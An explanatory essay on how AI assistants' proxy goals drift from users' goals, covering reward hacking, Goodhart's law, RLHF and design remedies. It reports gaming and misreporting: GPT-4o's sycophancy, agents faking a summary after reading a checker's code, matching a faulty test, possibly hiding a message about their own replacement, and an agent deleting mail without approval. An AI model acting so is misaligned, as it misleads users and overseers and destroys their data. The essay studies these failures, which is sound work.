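# Proxy goals in AI assistants: how they drift from what the user wants, and how to design against it

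## What an assistant pursues and what its user wants

An AI assistant is software, today usually a large language model with tools attached, that answers questions and carries out tasks for a person. Some assistants only converse. Others, which developers call agents, read files, send email, run code and book travel, often over many steps with nobody watching. An assistant is useful to the extent that it serves the user's goal, which includes the standards the user would insist on but did not state.

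Nobody can give a machine that goal in full, because the user leaves part of it unstated and notices another part only once something has gone wrong. Developers and users therefore supply a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal, such as a star rating, a count of finished tasks, a passed test or the literal wording of a request. This works tolerably most of the time, but it fails when the assistant scores well on the proxy while serving the user's goal less well, which researchers call reward hacking.

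### An inbox with five commitments

Take an assistant whose job is to clear a user's inbox of 100 messages. Five of them contain commitments, such as a deadline the user agreed to or a dinner the user promised to attend. The other 95 are newsletters, receipts and threads that have run their course. Each message the assistant clears saves the user 1 minute. Each commitment that vanishes along with a cleared message costs 60 minutes of apology and repair. The user's gain in minutes is then

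gain = messages cleared − 60 × commitments missed

Assistant A clears 80 messages and misses no commitments, which saves the user 80 minutes. Assistant B clears 98 messages but misses 3 commitments, which saves 98 minutes and loses 180, a net loss of 82 minutes. The user would be better off with no assistant than with B, but a developer who compares the two by messages cleared picks B.

The figures are invented, but the ranking does not depend much on them, because B is worse than A whenever a missed commitment loses the user more than 6 minutes. The count is also a reasonable measure up to a point. If an assistant sorts perfectly and clears the harmless messages first, each of the first 95 messages it clears saves the user a minute. After that, only commitments are left to clear.

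| Messages cleared | Commitments missed | Minutes gained or lost |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (assistant A) | 0 | +80 |
| 95 | 0 | +95 |
| 96 | 1 | +36 |
| 97 | 2 | −23 |
| 98 (assistant B) | 3 | −82 |
| 100 | 5 | −200 |

Any assistant that clears 98 of these messages must clear at least three commitments, however skilled it is. B lost commitments because of how many messages it cleared, since it sorted the mail as well as anyone could at that count.

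### Policies, pressure and hacking

A and B are two policies. A policy is the rule, usually a trained model, by which an assistant chooses what to do in each situation. Researchers compare policies with a reward function, a rule that turns behaviour into a number, and write J for the average total a policy earns. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies exists that the functions rank in opposite orders. The inbox supplies such a pair:

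J_count(B) > J_count(A), but J_user(B) < J_user(A)

Leaving something out of a proxy does not always have this effect. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot cleaning a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, since no plan can score higher on it and leave the owner worse off. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the first is worth 1 to the owner and the second is worth 2. Their rule of thumb is that omissions do little harm as long as everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing the proxy includes. The count of cleared messages fails that test badly, because it includes items worth 1 minute and omits items worth 60.

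*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the size of this discrepancy the proxy gap and defines it as the true value of an output minus its proxy score. If each cleared message scores one point, and each point is worth one minute, the gap is zero for A and −180 for B.

A hackable proxy does damage only if optimisation pressure drives the assistant towards the bad cases. Optimisation pressure is how strongly training or search selects for high proxy scores. A developer applies a little of it by comparing two inbox assistants and keeping the one with the higher count. Generating ten thousand variants and keeping the top scorer applies a lot, and will probably produce an assistant that clears all 100 messages.

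*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tests how often optimizing an imperfect proxy harder lowers the true reward. The researchers trained policies in small simulated worlds, such as grids with a goal in one corner, and gradually increased the optimization pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell below a peak it had reached at lower pressure. The researchers call the effect common but not universal. Their proxies were blends of randomly drawn reward functions, so the percentage can't be applied to commercial assistants, but the result suggests that optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always cause harm.

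### Goodhart's law

The pattern is named after Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England on monetary policy. In *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart recalls estimating a stable relationship between the money people held, their incomes and interest rates, which broke down within a couple of years. Similar relationships failed in other countries, and the worst failure nearly always involved the measure of money that the central bank had chosen to guide its policy. This led to his 1975 remark, in what he calls a "jocular footnote", that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about university audits in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant,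 2018) distinguishes four ways in which this happens.

### How an assistant learns from a reward model

Developers begin with a language model that has learned from a huge body of text how to continue a passage. They train it further on examples of good responses to get a base policy, which is the assistant's behaviour before anyone optimises it for the proxy. They then use reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT as a loop. The model receives a prompt and writes responses, the training system rates them, and an update makes the better-rated kind more likely.

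People cannot rate every response in a loop that runs for so long. So developers collect a smaller set of human judgements, typically by showing someone two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the answer. The reward model gives each response a single score r, and the usual formula turns two scores into a predicted choice:

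probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Training now looks for the policy that maximises

average r − β × (distance from the base policy)

The distance measures how far the assistant's probabilities for different responses have moved from the base policy's, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

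Early in this process, a rater's opinion replaces the user's goal. The rater may spend a minute on a response and isn't affected by its consequences. The reward model's prediction then replaces the rater's opinion. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe the result as compression, because accuracy, tone, safety and many other qualities are combined into one number. A sound argument and a fabricated one can therefore get the same score.

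### Four places where a proxy enters

The training reward is the most obvious proxy. Suppose a user shows an assistant a draft wedding speech and gives a thumbs-up to whichever reply is kindest. If those ratings are used in training, the assistant learns to be kind even about bad speeches. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout because the model had become markedly more sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them. OpenAI blamed the combined effect of several changes and said user feedback had probably amplified the problem.

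After training, a company uses product metrics to choose between versions of a model. The metrics don't adjust the model, but they still affect which version is released. OpenAI first gave the April update to a small group of users and looked at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The results were good, but some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called that decision wrong.

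*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) includes a test built around an everyday product metric, customer ratings. A customer-service agent for an imaginary company was told to share a rating link at the end of each conversation, and the researchers measured whether it left out the link more often with an angry customer than with a contented one. An agent that does so raises its average rating, and the company hears less from the customers it has let down.

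The wording of a request is also a proxy, one written by the user. Someone who asks an assistant to cut a report to one page wants the page a busy reader needs, but deleting everything after page one would also satisfy the wording. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (Yan and Cheng, 2026) makes this point about image generators. The software processes only a representation of the user's intent, built up from prompts, choices and ratings, and some of the intent can get lost before any optimisation begins. "Clear my inbox" loses the five commitments in the same way, because the user assumed those messages would be kept.

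Finally, an agent working alone needs some check to decide when it has finished. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models a batch of small jobs, including one to summarise an article whose file was empty. The models knew that a program would check only whether every job had an answer in roughly the right format. In one run Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, read the checker's code and made up a summary. A note saying that the file was empty would have served the user better. Programmers meet the same problem with unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code gives the expected output. In another setting one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so a model could pass them all only by writing code to match the mistake.

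The researchers count an action as specification gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation but developers or users did not intend it. Some writers reserve "reward hacking" for this behaviour during training and "specification gaming" for the same behaviour in a finished model, while others call both "reward hacking". Every leading model in the study gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. These models all date from 2025 and have since been superseded. In one setting, the assistant sorted the messages in a user's inbox into ones to read and ones to ignore. One message was a colleague's suggestion to switch to a better email assistant. The researchers tested whether models hid that message more often than a matching one about replacing an assistant for Slack, the workplace chat service.

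### Incompetence and misuse

An assistant may fail because it cannot do its task, which is a different problem from doing the wrong task well. *EmailBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents handling office email, records a case of such incompetence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work through an inbox in a set order and report a final count, but it stopped partway, after saying in its last message that it would continue fetching mail. The run still earned enough points to pass and failed only because it missed a requirement that the graders treated as critical, so the points total alone would have been another misleading proxy.

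Other cases are harder to classify. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to a real inbox. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) notes that the product's website opens by promising that it "Clears your inbox". Yue had told the agent to confirm before acting, but it began rapidly deleting mail, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. This looks like a severe case of assistant B's behavior, but Yue said the agent had lost the instruction during context compaction, a step in which software replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a shorter summary (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1542*, 2026).

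*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation. The researchers asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and to do nothing until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when a scripted message told it to continue, it deleted mail without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, and 28 of those ended in deletions, compared with 2 of the 25 in which the instruction survived. The main fault was therefore one of memory, as the researchers showed by repeating the instruction after compaction, which reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Those 13 are hard to explain by memory loss alone, because the agent had the instruction and still deleted mail. The experiment does not settle whether the pull of the unfinished task or ordinary unreliability was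 to blame.

The distinction between incompetence and reward hacking matters because a more skilled model is less likely to fail through incompetence but may hack its reward more. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model in each pair gamed its specification 32% to 170% more often. In the more complicated settings, some of the earlier models got stuck before they reached anything they could exploit.

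Misuse is also a different problem, because the assistant does exactly what its user wants, but what the user wants is harmful. For example, a user may tell an assistant to delete messages that a court has demanded, and the assistant may do so flawlessly. Safeguards against such users do little about proxy goals. At the time of the April 2025 update, OpenAI's safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm that a malicious user might do. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, and the existing tests were unlikely to catch a model that flatters people who make ordinary requests.

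## Deciding which of the user's wishes should govern

Assistants A and B were easy to rank because the inbox example defined the user's goal in advance as minutes saved. Real users don't state their goals as a formula. They make requests, click on things, and sometimes say how they would like to spend their time, and a developer has to decide which of these the proxy should represent. The developer has to decide this before choosing a measure, because nobody can judge a proxy without knowing what it is supposed to represent.

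### Five readings of one request

The literal instruction is what the user asked for, taken word for word, and the intention is what the user wanted to achieve. Revealed preference, a term from economics, is what the user's choices show they prefer, even if they say otherwise. Considered preference is what the user would endorse after thinking it over, knowing the facts. Interests, or well-being, are what is good for the user, whether or not the user agrees.

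Suppose the owner of the same 100-message inbox opens a celebrity newsletter every morning but would like to stop, ignores notices from the bank, and answers work mail at midnight.

| What governs | What the assistant does when asked to "clear my inbox" |
|---|---|
| Literal instruction | Removes all 100 messages |
| Intention | Removes the clutter and keeps the five commitments |
| Revealed preference | Keeps the newsletter and removes the bank's notices |
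| Considered preference | Keeps the commitments and the bank's notices, and cancels the newsletter |
| Interests | Does the same, and also holds back work mail late at night |

When an assistant follows instructions literally, the user knows what it will do, can check afterwards that it did so, and doesn't depend on a guess about what they want. But people leave out whatever seems obvious to them. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up the desktop and loses every file on it (OpenAI, 2025). People also make mistakes, and a literal assistant will act on a message even if the user accidentally left out a "not".

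Following the user's intention fixes both of those cases, but it doesn't help when the intention is itself a mistake. If someone writes a furious resignation letter at midnight and asks the assistant to fix the grammar and send it, the assistant may harm them by doing so, even though it understood what they wanted.

A company can observe choices without asking anyone, and choices sometimes correct what people say about themselves. But people often choose by accident. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, borrow a case in which someone on a subway platform wants the uptown train but, absorbed in conversation with a friend, steps onto the downtown one. Judged by that choice, the traveller prefers to go downtown. The celebrity newsletter involves the same error over a longer period, since a habit the user dislikes looks the same as a preference in a record of their choices.

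London and Heidari centre their account on considered preference. They write v for a person's well-informed, considered values and u for any other preference the person acts on. Acting on u is harmless when the choice is between a wooden pencil and a mechanical one. When more is at stake, they regard a choice that departs from v as a breakdown in the person's agency. But nobody can observe v. Users seldom work out what they would endorse, and their resolutions can be unrealistic. For example, a user may sincerely decide to answer every message personally within a day, and an assistant that holds them to it will add to the strain of a difficult week. Some people would also endorse serious danger. London and Heidari give the example of climbing steep mountains without safety gear, and accept that society can reasonably prohibit activities that risky.

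Well-being covers harms that the user doesn't notice. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define it broadly as how far an interaction supports a person's functioning and life in the long run, rather than their current mood. They describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer on any given evening, but repeated over several weeks it can delay an honest look at the situation, even though no single reply is bad enough for a rater to mark down.

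But a developer who aims directly at well-being has to decide what it consists of. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, imagines a company that revises its assistant to push back on requests more often because it believes users are better off with some resistance. The company expects the change to reduce engagement and announces it in advance. The revision overrides settings that some users had chosen for how the assistant works with them. Lange argues that the company has wronged these users even if it is right about what is good for them.

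### A test based on the user's own plans

London and Heidari turn considered preference into a test of whether an assistant has helped someone. They build on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges people's situations by what they are able to do and be, such as reading, staying healthy or keeping up with friends. One complete combination of such activities is b. Which combinations a person can reach depends on their resources x, their personal characteristics c, the conditions of their society s, and the way f in which they put the resources to use:

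b = f(x; s, c)

Q is the set of all combinations open to the person. An assistant counts as a resource, so gaining one changes Q to Q′.

The person's considered values v give each combination a separate score for each of their life goals. One combination beats another only if it scores at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. The combinations in Q that nothing else in Q beats form a set M, which contains the best lives open to this person by their own standards. London and Heidari hold that an interaction is permissible only if it leaves the person something at least as good as each of these:

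for every b in M, there is some b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ≥ v(b)

To count as assistance with the person's life plans, the interaction must also offer something better than at least one member of M.

Suppose a user has two life goals, career and family, and the best weeks open to them score (6, 4) and (4, 6) on those goals. An inbox assistant that frees an hour a day might make (7, 4) and (4, 7) possible, which passes the test. Another assistant answers work mail very well but loses personal invitations, so the best weeks become (8, 4) and (5, 5). This assistant fails because no available week now matches the earlier family score of 6, even though the highest total has risen from 10 to 12. A developer who added up the scores would miss the loss. London and Heidari never add them up, so they also avoid the disputed assumption that a person has a single utility function.

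London and Heidari's test also separates real help from novelty. They count a benefit as meaningful if it advances the projects a person cares about or improves the person's access to basic capabilities such as health and friendship. A smart speaker that plays music without the user reaching for a phone adds something to Q, but they count that as a weak benefit because for many people it does nothing for those projects.

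The scores in the inbox example are invented, and a developer would have trouble getting real ones. London and Heidari don't intend anyone to program their conditions into a computer, and they treat a person's values as fixed, though values change. Their framework is more useful as a source of questions for a design team, such as how much users depend on the system. London and Heidari point out that once people rely on a system for something critical, its faults become high-stakes even if the task looks mundane. A user who has stopped reading their own mail has more to lose from a missed commitment than one who still skims it every evening.

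### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values, listing faithfulness to human intent first. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions as they take more consequential actions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company's description of faithfulness to intent as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The October 2025 wording is therefore probably still a fair guide to how OpenAI wants its models to interpret requests.

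In one version of its guidance, OpenAI tells the assistant to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. If an instruction is ambiguous, the assistant should assume that the user wants roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. It should also assume that the user has a weak preference for things like truth, kindness and self-actualisation, unless there is evidence otherwise.

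The assistant must not use these inferences to pursue the user's long-term goals in ways that the instructions neither state nor logically require. Its actions must follow the user's intention, though the user's interests can affect what it says. If a user is having trouble with a peer, for instance, the assistant can suggest how to approach the peer but must never message the peer on its own initiative. During a longer task, it must stay within the scope it agreed on with the user, even when going outside that scope seems to be in the user's best interest. It may politely push back on a request that runs against the user's interests, provided that it respects the user's final decision.

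In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and to delete promotional mail from the last six months. OpenAI recommends that the assistant warn the user that mistakes could be hard to undo, offer to show them a list before unsubscribing, and offer to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. OpenAI treats starting the bulk deletion immediately as a violation, even though the user literally asked for it.

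A failing software test is a harder case. OpenAI mentions test failures only in passing, when it describes a user who might paste in code and a test failure without instructions, "hoping for a fix". Suppose instead that the user asks only for the test to pass. An assistant could repair the code, write the expected answer into it, or delete the test. The rule about underlying intent favours the repair, because people normally run tests to find out whether their code works. If the test itself checks for a wrong answer, as one did in the experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, no honest repair will make it pass. OpenAI tells the assistant to take special care when the user may have made a mistake, and to lean towards asking before it does anything with serious downsides. That would favour reporting the faulty test over writing code to match it.

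A user who has a demonstration in ten minutes and only wants the test to pass can say so. Otherwise, the assistant has to decide how much weight to give a plain instruction against the user's likely purpose, and a general rule about intent doesn't settle that. Mowshowitz raises a similar problem with the 2026 revision, whose new examples often have answers too obvious to help a model much with difficult cases.

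The 2025 text says the assistant must not adopt revenue or upselling as a goal. In OpenAI's example, a user on the free plan who has little money is wondering whether to upgrade, and the assistant should compare the plans and mention that the free one may well be enough. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a section added in the same month, "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. OpenAI placed that section at the root level, where neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can override it. So on this point the company does put users' well-being ahead of what they choose, even if they think of the assistant as a companion.

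The Spec records an aim. OpenAI stated in the 2025 version that its production models did not yet fully reflect it.

### The charge of paternalism

Whenever an assistant looks past the literal request, users can reasonably complain that someone else is deciding what they want. Competent adults are entitled to make their own mistakes, and a company that claims to know its users' true wishes can justify almost anything.

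London and Heidari use the subway case to work out when interference is acceptable. The friend on the platform jumps onto the train, grabs the traveller by the hand and pulls them off. The traveller is annoyed until the friend explains that it was the wrong train. For London and Heidari this is justified paternalism, and they set four conditions for it:

1. The person interfering knows what the other would choose if they were well informed and thinking clearly.
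2. The other person is unaware of some fact that would change their choice.
3. There is no way to tell them in time for them to choose for themselves.
4. The interference does no more harm than the mistake would.

If the friend had injured the traveller, or stopped the whole train from leaving, the rescue would have failed the fourth condition.

Software assistants will rarely meet the third condition. The friend had only a second or two before the doors closed, but an assistant can nearly always consult the user before it acts. With the midnight resignation letter, it can correct the grammar and ask whether the user would rather send it in the morning. If the user says to send it now, the assistant has told them all it knows and has no remaining reason to refuse. An agent working unattended can meet the third condition. Suppose it has instructions to pay a supplier's invoice at midnight,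 but a suspicious email changed the supplier's bank details an hour earlier and the user is asleep. Holding the payment satisfies all four conditions, because the user would not want to pay a fraudster, doesn't know about the email and can't be reached, and a delay until morning would do little harm.

This is most of the answer to the complaint. An assistant can look beyond a request to the user's own standards, which it infers from what they have said, corrected or insisted on before, and it can then check its interpretation with them. Keeping the five commitments when told to clear the inbox is not paternalistic in any troubling sense, because the user would object if they disappeared. It would be paternalistic to hold back work email at night because sleep is good for people, unless the user had asked for help with sleeping.

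The first condition requires the assistant to know the user's values, but it can usually only guess at them. Checking every guess would wear the user out, and OpenAI warns that people who must confirm trivial steps may get into the habit of approving everything. London and Heidari judge an interference largely by whether it matches the person's own values, but Lange also requires the person's authorisation. Lange compares a company that imposes its view of the good life to a trustee who invests a client's money competently but according to the trustee's own ideology. For a product that millions of people use, Lange's requirement looks safer, because a company can record what users agreed to but can seldom prove what they would have agreed to.

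### Letting the user choose the role

Anderson and colleagues propose to get that authorisation in advance. They want providers to offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being. Users would also choose the assistant's role. A concierge carries out the request, a collaborator thinks it through with the user, and a coach challenges the user when it matters. Any challenge would come with a short reason tied to the user's stated goals or to evidence, and the user could always overrule it. The proposal covers personal matters such as relationships, habits and hard decisions. For coding, summarising and finding information, Anderson and colleagues accept immediate preference as a reasonable objective.

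Part of the case for a separate mode is evidence that ratings and engagement can diverge from users' interests. Another part is Anderson and colleagues' argument that training on preferences has made every assistant a concierge by default, with blunt refusal as the only alternative. Users complain when an assistant is too flattering, and also when a company makes it colder. If people could say which role they wanted, developers would no longer have to find one manner that suits everybody.

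A critic might say that preference training produces assistants that most people like, and that a moralising assistant would drive them away. Anderson and colleagues reply that they would leave the default alone. Another objection is that tracking people's lives for weeks is intrusive and yields poor data. They answer that the follow-ups should be voluntary and minimal, and that companies already train on engagement, which can shape people's lives without anyone auditing the effect. They concede much of the objection about paternalism. They say that choice, stated reasons and the power to overrule all help, but that the way a company labels its modes and sets its defaults still steers people, so those decisions need auditing too.

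A role that the user picks at the start of a conversation may also be wrong an hour later. Anderson and colleagues cite reports of users who became increasingly delusional while the assistant stayed as enthusiastic and collaborative as it had been at the start. They propose that the assistant notice such patterns, name them and ask whether the user wants a different mode. This helps users who will listen, but the people who most need a coach may be the least likely to choose one, and a voluntary mode can't help them. Everyone else can use it to turn a considered preference into an instruction, so that the assistant is doing what they asked when it challenges them.

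### When the business wants something else

So far the choice has been among the user's own wishes, but the developer has wishes too, and so does any business that offers the assistant to its customers. Lange discusses an analysis by Gabriel and Keeling, two of the many contributors to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), who treat alignment as involving four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. One failure they identify is an AI system that advances the developer's interests at the user's expense. They think the usual framings of alignment tend to leave this failure out.

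Lange proposes treating the developer as a fiduciary. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, exercises judgement over matters central to another person's welfare when that person can't adequately protect themselves. Users of an assistant can't inspect its training or verify whose interests it serves, and they come to rely on it as they give it more of their history. Lange argues that the developer undertakes a fiduciary role by building a product that presents itself as acting for the user, because this invites users to rely on it, whatever the terms of service say. Using a tool once isn't enough to create this relationship, but using a general-purpose assistant for months, configuring it and trusting it with personal context is. For an inbox assistant, weeks would seem to be enough.

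The developer therefore has four duties. Loyalty means not putting its own interests above the user's, and care means making competent, informed decisions. Good faith means changing the product only for permitted purposes, and candour means telling users what they need to know to protect themselves.

The duty of loyalty applies to the choice of a proxy, and Lange distinguishes three kinds of metric. Signals that track benefit to users create no conflict of interest. Satisfaction scores are an imperfect proxy, so relying on them is at first a question of competence, which falls under the duty of care. It becomes disloyal if the company knows how the scores mislead and leaves them uncorrected because a correction would reduce engagement. Engagement metrics tied to retention or revenue create a conflict of interest from the start. For example, a maker of inbox software might measure how often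 users retrieve a message from the archive, how many stars they give, and how many minutes a day they spend in the app, a figure that would probably fall if the product worked well.

Such a conflict is a breach even if nobody is harmed. A trustee who invests a client's money in a venture that also profits the trustee has done wrong even if the venture succeeds. Fiduciary doctrine therefore requires the developer to eliminate the conflict if it can. Otherwise, the developer must neutralise it, for example by separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that decide on training, and by bringing in independent reviewers. If neither is possible, it must stop the activity. Lange doubts that neutralising the conflict will be easy, because the engagement figure is often closely tied to what the company optimises. Dropping the figure from training and release decisions would be simpler,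 if the company could do it.

The duty of care also obliges the developer to look for patterns that build up over months, because the developer can see them in aggregate data and users reading one conversation at a time can't. The inbox is an extreme case, because users don't notice the absence of a message they never saw. Lange admits that this obligation also gives the company a reason to watch its users more closely.

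Legal scholars have disputed proposals like this one. Khan and Pozen, whose objections Lange reports, argued against treating digital platforms in general as fiduciaries. They said that the conflict is built into the business, that courts could not enforce the duties at such a scale, and that the label might crowd out stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the claim to long-term relationships with assistants and presenting it as a complement to regulation. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it leaves the enforcement problem largely unsolved. Easterbrook and Fischel hold that fiduciary duties are only default terms of a contract, which would presumably let a company disclaim them in the small print. Lange does not settle that dispute.

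OpenAI ranks the instructions of the deploying business, which it calls the developer, above the user's but below its own rules. A shop can tell the assistant not to bring up competitors, and a tutoring company can tell it to give hints instead of answers, even when the pupil demands the solution. OpenAI justifies this latitude by arguing that businesses that restrict their users too much will lose them to others. The argument is plausible for the tutor, since pupils notice when it withholds an answer, but much weaker for instructions that users never see. If the maker of an inbox assistant quietly told it to keep sponsors' newsletters at the top, few users would find out, so the company would lose few of them to competitors.

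### Writing the goal down

A developer can settle most of this before choosing a measure by writing a short goal statement with the user, or with a sample of users if the product has many. The developer of the inbox assistant might proceed as follows.

1. Write down the request, and next to it the result the user hopes for. "Clear my inbox" becomes "When I open my mail, I see only what needs me."
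2. List the standards the user would insist on, with the evidence for each. A complaint about a missed deadline is good evidence that commitments come first.
3. Turn anything that rests only on a habit, or on someone's idea of what is good for the user, into a question. "You open this newsletter every day. Do you want to keep it?"
4. Set out what the assistant may do alone, what it must ask about and when its permission runs out.
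5. Name everyone else who has a stake in the result, and state which of their aims the assistant must not serve.
6. Try the draft on the user with a few awkward cases, such as a newsletter that contains an invitation, and rewrite it where the user disagrees.

The finished statement could be as short as this:

> Leave in my inbox anything that I have promised, that someone is waiting for, or that has a date on it. Archive the rest. If you aren't sure, leave it and put it on a list for me to see in the evening. Never delete anything, and never unsubscribe me or reply to anyone without asking. Ignore how much time I spend in the app and who sent the newsletter. Ask me again in three months whether this is still what I want.

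## Choosing a measure and predicting how it will fail

The inbox owner now has a written goal, but to rank a thousand versions of an assistant, a developer needs a number, such as the count of archived messages, the share of them that the user later retrieves, or an average star rating. Good work improves all of these, but so do other things. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms by which a measure can diverge from its goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Each has its own warning sign, so it helps to know which one is likely to affect a given measure. Below, G stands for how well the assistant serves the user's goal and M for the measure.

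### Regressional failure: the winner was partly lucky

A developer tries 200 versions of the assistant, each for a week on a few volunteers' mail, and keeps the one with the best ratings. That version is probably good, but it probably also had an easy week, with few ambiguous messages and volunteers in a generous mood. Selecting for a high M selects for noise as well as for the part of M that reflects G. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional failure and regard it as unavoidable, because every inexact measure contains some noise.

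In the simplest model M = G + noise, where G and the noise are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then

expected G, given M = M × (variance of G) / (variance of G + variance of noise) = M / 2

A version that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5, and one that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. The higher scorer is still the better choice, and the developer goes wrong only by taking the score as the true value. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, credits Garrabrant with observing that choosing the top score remains the best strategy in a case like this.

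Decision analysts call the same effect the optimiser's curse. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives figures for options that are all truly worth 0, when the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The average disappointment is about 0.85 with three options and about 2 with 30. It shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed a mistake in the original simulation, and this pattern still held.

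The usual remedy is Bayesian. The developer pulls each estimate back towards what they would have expected beforehand, with a stronger pull on noisier estimates. This lowers the high scores but doesn't change the ranking if all the estimates are equally noisy. The ranking can change if some tests were more precise than others. Suppose one version scored 2 in a large trial whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, and another scored 4 in a tiny trial with a standard deviation of 2. The formula gives the first an expected value of 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6 and the second 4 × 1/5 = 0.8, so the developer should keep the version with the lower score. The correction depends on knowing how noisy each test was, and Arbital warns that a search over very many options will tend to find the ones for which the assumptions about noise are wrong.

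The distribution of the errors also matters. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results for cases where extreme errors are more common than in a bell curve. If the goal has the heavier tail, so that extreme values are relatively more common in the goal than in the error, selecting for higher scores keeps helping. As the error's tail grows heavier, selection becomes useless and eventually harmful. A software bug can produce such an error. If one version in a thousand counts every archived message a hundred times, a developer who compares ten versions will rarely encounter the bug, but one who compares ten thousand will almost certainly choose a version that has it.

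Regressional failure shows up as a drop in score when the developer tests the winning version again on new mail. The drop is usually larger when the developer has compared more versions.

### Extremal failure: the pattern stops holding

In an extremal failure, optimisation pushes a measure to values at which the pattern that justified it no longer holds. Suppose the assistant also writes an evening digest of what it has archived. The developer looks at old digests of 200 to 400 words, finds that users read the shorter ones more often, and makes brevity the measure. This is reasonable within that range, but an assistant that optimises hard for brevity will send a useless five-word digest.

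Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The developer may have fitted too simple a pattern, since a short stretch of a curve looks like a straight line. Or the relationship may change at some point, as it does when an instrument under-reads winds stronger than it was designed to measure. The count of cleared messages fails in the second way once only the five commitments are left.

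*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* treats regressional and extremal failures as mistakes of over-optimisation that people should be able to avoid. That view is fair for the digest, because anyone can see that five words is far from 200. It is harder to apply that view to a language model's replies, because they can become extreme in ways that nobody thought to measure.

A score outside the range in which anyone has compared the measure M with the goal G is a warning sign. A developer can notice it before any harm occurs, which isn't true of most warning signs. More data from the ordinary range won't show whether M still tracks G at that score.

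### Causal failure: the measure moves and the goal doesn't

In a causal failure, the measure and the goal are related, but the assistant changes the measure without affecting the goal. Suppose people with light workloads have both empty inboxes and little stress. A survey might find that people with empty inboxes feel less stressed, and a developer could wrongly conclude that emptying inboxes relieves stress. An assistant that archives everything would empty the inbox but leave the workload unchanged.

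The assistant may set the measure directly, by marking every message as read so that the unread count falls to zero. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who alters the grades. It may also act on a link between the goal and the measure. Users rarely need to retrieve messages from the archive when their mail is well sorted, but a redesign that puts the archive three menus deep will also reduce retrievals. Or the assistant may act on something that influences both the goal and the measure. A teacher who drills pupils in general test-taking raises their marks on two different tests, and afterwards a pupil's mark on one probably predicts their mark on the other less well.

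*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives a clear example from the training of a legal-reasoning model. The researchers rewarded surface features of the answers, including citations and legal phrasing. Careful legal answers often have these features, but adding them doesn't make an answer correct. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward, which depended on correctness, stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The correlation between the two was also near zero, so optimising the proxy neither noticeably raised nor lowered the true reward.

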